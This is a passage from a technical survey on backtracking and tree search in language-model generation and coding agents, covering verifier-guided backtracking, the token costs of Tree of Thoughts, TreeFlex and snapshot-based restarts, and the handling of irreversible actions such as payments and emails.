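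If the walk ends at a partial answer, the algorithm starts again, so the total is roughly H³ turns. A variant that spends more time at complete answers reduces this to roughly H². The total is still squared because a walk that goes forwards and backwards equally often needs about H² moves to cover a distance of H. Before the other factors are included, that is 100 moves for the ten-step filing job if each step is one move, and a million for a 1,000-token answer if each token is one move. The method therefore looks more practical for a workflow with a few large steps.

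The scores don't have to be very accurate. If they can be wrong by a factor of two, the bound on the number of turns grows 16-fold, but the output can still come as close to the target as the user wants.

The assumption of bounded relative error is strict in another respect, because it requires a score of zero for any partial answer that has no chance of success and a positive score for any that could still succeed. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a verifier that sometimes mistakes a dead end for a promising start. Many workflows also lack an exact final check, including the filing job, where a simple assertion can pass a wrong total.

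Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result for the case where scores are accurate only on average and there is no exact final check. Most answers that are likely under the target distribution still have a reasonable chance of appearing, but the bound on the number of turns grows with the fifth power of the length.

#### Small experiments

To save time, the experiments stop the walk as soon as it reaches a complete answer, which can leave some of the bias. In the worked example with three letters, stopping then would make the first letter "a" 50.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% without backtracking and 50% in the target.

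Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with methods that only move forwards:

- **Three letters.** With a trained verifier instead of an artificial bias, VGB stayed closer to the target distribution, and its advantage grew with length.
- **Parity.** At many positions the verifier had to learn whether a count was odd or even, which neural networks find hard, but later positions revealed the answer. VGB found an acceptable answer in less time, and its advantage grew with length.
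- **Bracket strings.** On 32-character strings, none of the other methods' settings beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.
- **Python test cases.** A model with half a billion parameters wrote tests for the same kind of list function as in Botta's experiment. VGB's outputs matched the target distribution of test lengths better, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. The share of distinct tests was almost the same (37.4% against 37.0%).

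All of these tasks are small, and the models are tiny by the standards of late 2026. VGB also usually needed more computation than the simpler methods. The experiments support the theory about accumulating errors, but they don't test whether VGB improves a long workflow with tools and documents.

Later papers have mostly extended the method to other kinds of generation. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts it to models that fill in text in any order. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts it to continuous outputs such as images, and reports that verifier errors can slow the walk and that the computation needed for scoring can cancel the gains when the budget is small.

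A verifier that is wrong about the task can still make guided generation worse than no guidance. One question in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* was about guide words, the words at the top of a dictionary page that show its alphabetical range. A plain vote among the model's answers was right, but the verifier favored answers that treated guide words as words with related meanings, which led the search towards a wrong answer.

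### The token cost of Tree of Thoughts

Tree search generates and scores many branches that never reach the final answer. Bhat and colleagues measured this extra work when they compared interwhen with other methods. Their version of Tree of Thoughts kept two partial solutions at a time and went up to eight levels deep. The same model, Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, proposed each next state and rated it on a scale from "sure" to "impossible".

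| Task | Single chain of reasoning | Tree of Thoughts | Tokens relative to a single chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 9.4× |
| Mazes | 88.5% | 90.3% | 7.5× |
| Positions on a map | 74.7% | 75.6% | 6.7× |
| Logic puzzles | 95.5% | 17.2% | 8.6× |
| Larger logic puzzles | 79.2% | 1.2% | 8.8× |
| Writing verified code | 56.1% | 51.9% | 16.8× |
| Writing specifications | 25.4% | 29.6% | 18.3× |

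Tree of Thoughts used about 7 to 18 times as many tokens and did clearly worse on the logic puzzles. One possible reason is that the model already explores and corrects itself within a single long chain, and splitting the work into short pieces interrupts this. The puzzles also have many linked constraints, so a partial solution may be hard to rate. Bhat and colleagues did not test these explanations, and a different prompt or a deeper tree might have done better.

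The verifier's quality also matters. Tree of Thoughts relied on the model's own ratings, while interwhen checked with code and backtracked only when a rule failed. On the logic puzzles, interwhen solved 98.5% with 9% more tokens than a single chain. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes VerMCTS, a search method that applies a logical verifier to partial programs at each node, so that the programs it produces meet their formal specification.

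### Tree search for software agents

Most coding agents don't use tree search. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of their source code, finds that the usual design is a single loop of thinking, acting and reading the result. Backtracking is difficult partly because an agent changes files, installs packages and starts programs, and deleting the last few messages from its conversation undoes none of this. As *SPROUT* (2026) points out, the agent's context then no longer matches its environment. For example, the context may show a file in its original state after the discarded branch has edited it.

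DARS-Agent, one of the systems in *Inside the Scaffold*, backtracks by resetting its environment and repeating every action on the path to the chosen node, so returning to step 50 means running 50 actions again. Saving snapshots of the environment avoids this repetition but takes storage.

#### Letting the agent choose where to return

Li and colleagues' system, TreeFlex, replaces the fixed search procedure with the agent's own judgement. The agent works on one branch at a time and ends each stretch of work by saving a node, which contains a snapshot of the code and a short summary. The same model then reads all the nodes' summaries, picks a node to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. The system restores that node's code and context, leaving out the other branches.

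After training, a 9-billion-parameter model with TreeFlex fixed 54.9% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified. FoldAgent, which sends subtasks to temporary branches but cannot return to them later, fixed 43.3%. TreeFlex took 29.3 minutes per bug, compared with 6.4 minutes for FoldAgent.

Much of the difference between TreeFlex and FoldAgent may have little to do with backtracking. Before training, TreeFlex fixed 51.1%, while FoldAgent fixed 49.5% when Li and colleagues prompted it to work in small, checkable pieces. As training improved TreeFlex's results, the share of runs in which it returned to an earlier node fell from 43% to 12%. Shorter contexts and a more orderly way of finishing could explain part of the gain.

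One test on research questions compared TreeFlex with an ordinary agent at similar numbers of searches and document readings. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model with TreeFlex answered 48.8% of the questions correctly, using about 30 searches and readings per run. Five runs of an ordinary agent, combined by majority vote, used 27 and answered 44.0% correctly. TreeFlex's advantage was largest on questions that an ordinary agent rarely solved.

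Search also did well when running code decided which branches to continue. The system in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tries up to eight combinations of code location and repair method. It runs a test that reproduces the bug, both with and without the repair, to check whether the repair made the difference. It also runs the project's existing tests and uses the combined score to drop weak branches or stop the search. It fixed 52.8% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for eight separate attempts, and took less than half as many agent steps.

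#### When starting again works better

Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, found the opposite when the search had only weak signals to guide it. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on five command-line tasks, with five trials per task and a million tokens per trial. One method made three fresh attempts. The other, the search, made one attempt, saved snapshots of the whole machine along the way, and started up to two new agents from the most promising snapshots. Fresh attempts solved 17 of the 25 trials, and the search solved six.

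Graviet and Shah give several reasons. The first attempt and its continuations shared one token budget, so each could run out. A snapshot also preserves mistakes, and new agents tended to build on a plausible but wrong solution instead of questioning it. They had the previous agent's files but not its understanding of them. One new agent used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. The system also chose snapshots by signs of activity, such as file edits and test runs, which are weak evidence that the work is on the right track.

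Continuing from a snapshot was better when the progress was hard to recreate. In a task designed to test this, the agent's earlier work included a database that the version-control system did not track. With 200,000 tokens left, agents that started from a full snapshot finished the task in four of five trials. Agents that started from the beginning, or from only the saved code changes, never finished it.

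In the filing workflow, the saved state is small and easy to understand, so a new attempt can use it without having to work out how the previous one worked. The new attempt could still start from a wrong figure, which is a reason to save each figure's source as well and to go back further if a second attempt also fails.

### Actions that cannot be undone

All of these methods assume that returning to a node restores the situation there. This is true of text and often true of files. A snapshot restores the agent's own machine, but it can't recall an email, reverse a payment or restore a record the agent deleted from someone else's database.

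When actions have lasting effects, trying several branches can do more damage than a single run. A search that carries out four ways to complete a purchase may make four purchases. Some web agents return to an earlier page by resetting the browser and repeating the actions that led there. This works for reading pages, but returning to a page reached after a payment would mean paying again.

A search can explore such actions safely in a simulator, for example a copy of the database or a test version of the payment system. The results are reliable only to the extent that the simulator behaves like the real system. A language model can also predict what an action would do, as in some tree-search systems for planning, but a wrong prediction can make a harmful branch look safe.

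Without a simulator, the search has to end before the irreversible action, much as interwhen holds back such tool calls until it has checked them. Workflow designers can make this easier by putting irreversible steps last. Every step of the filing job up to the written summary only reads documents or produces text, so the workflow can go back as often as its budget allows. If it then sends the summary to investors, it needs a checkpoint and its strongest check just before sending.
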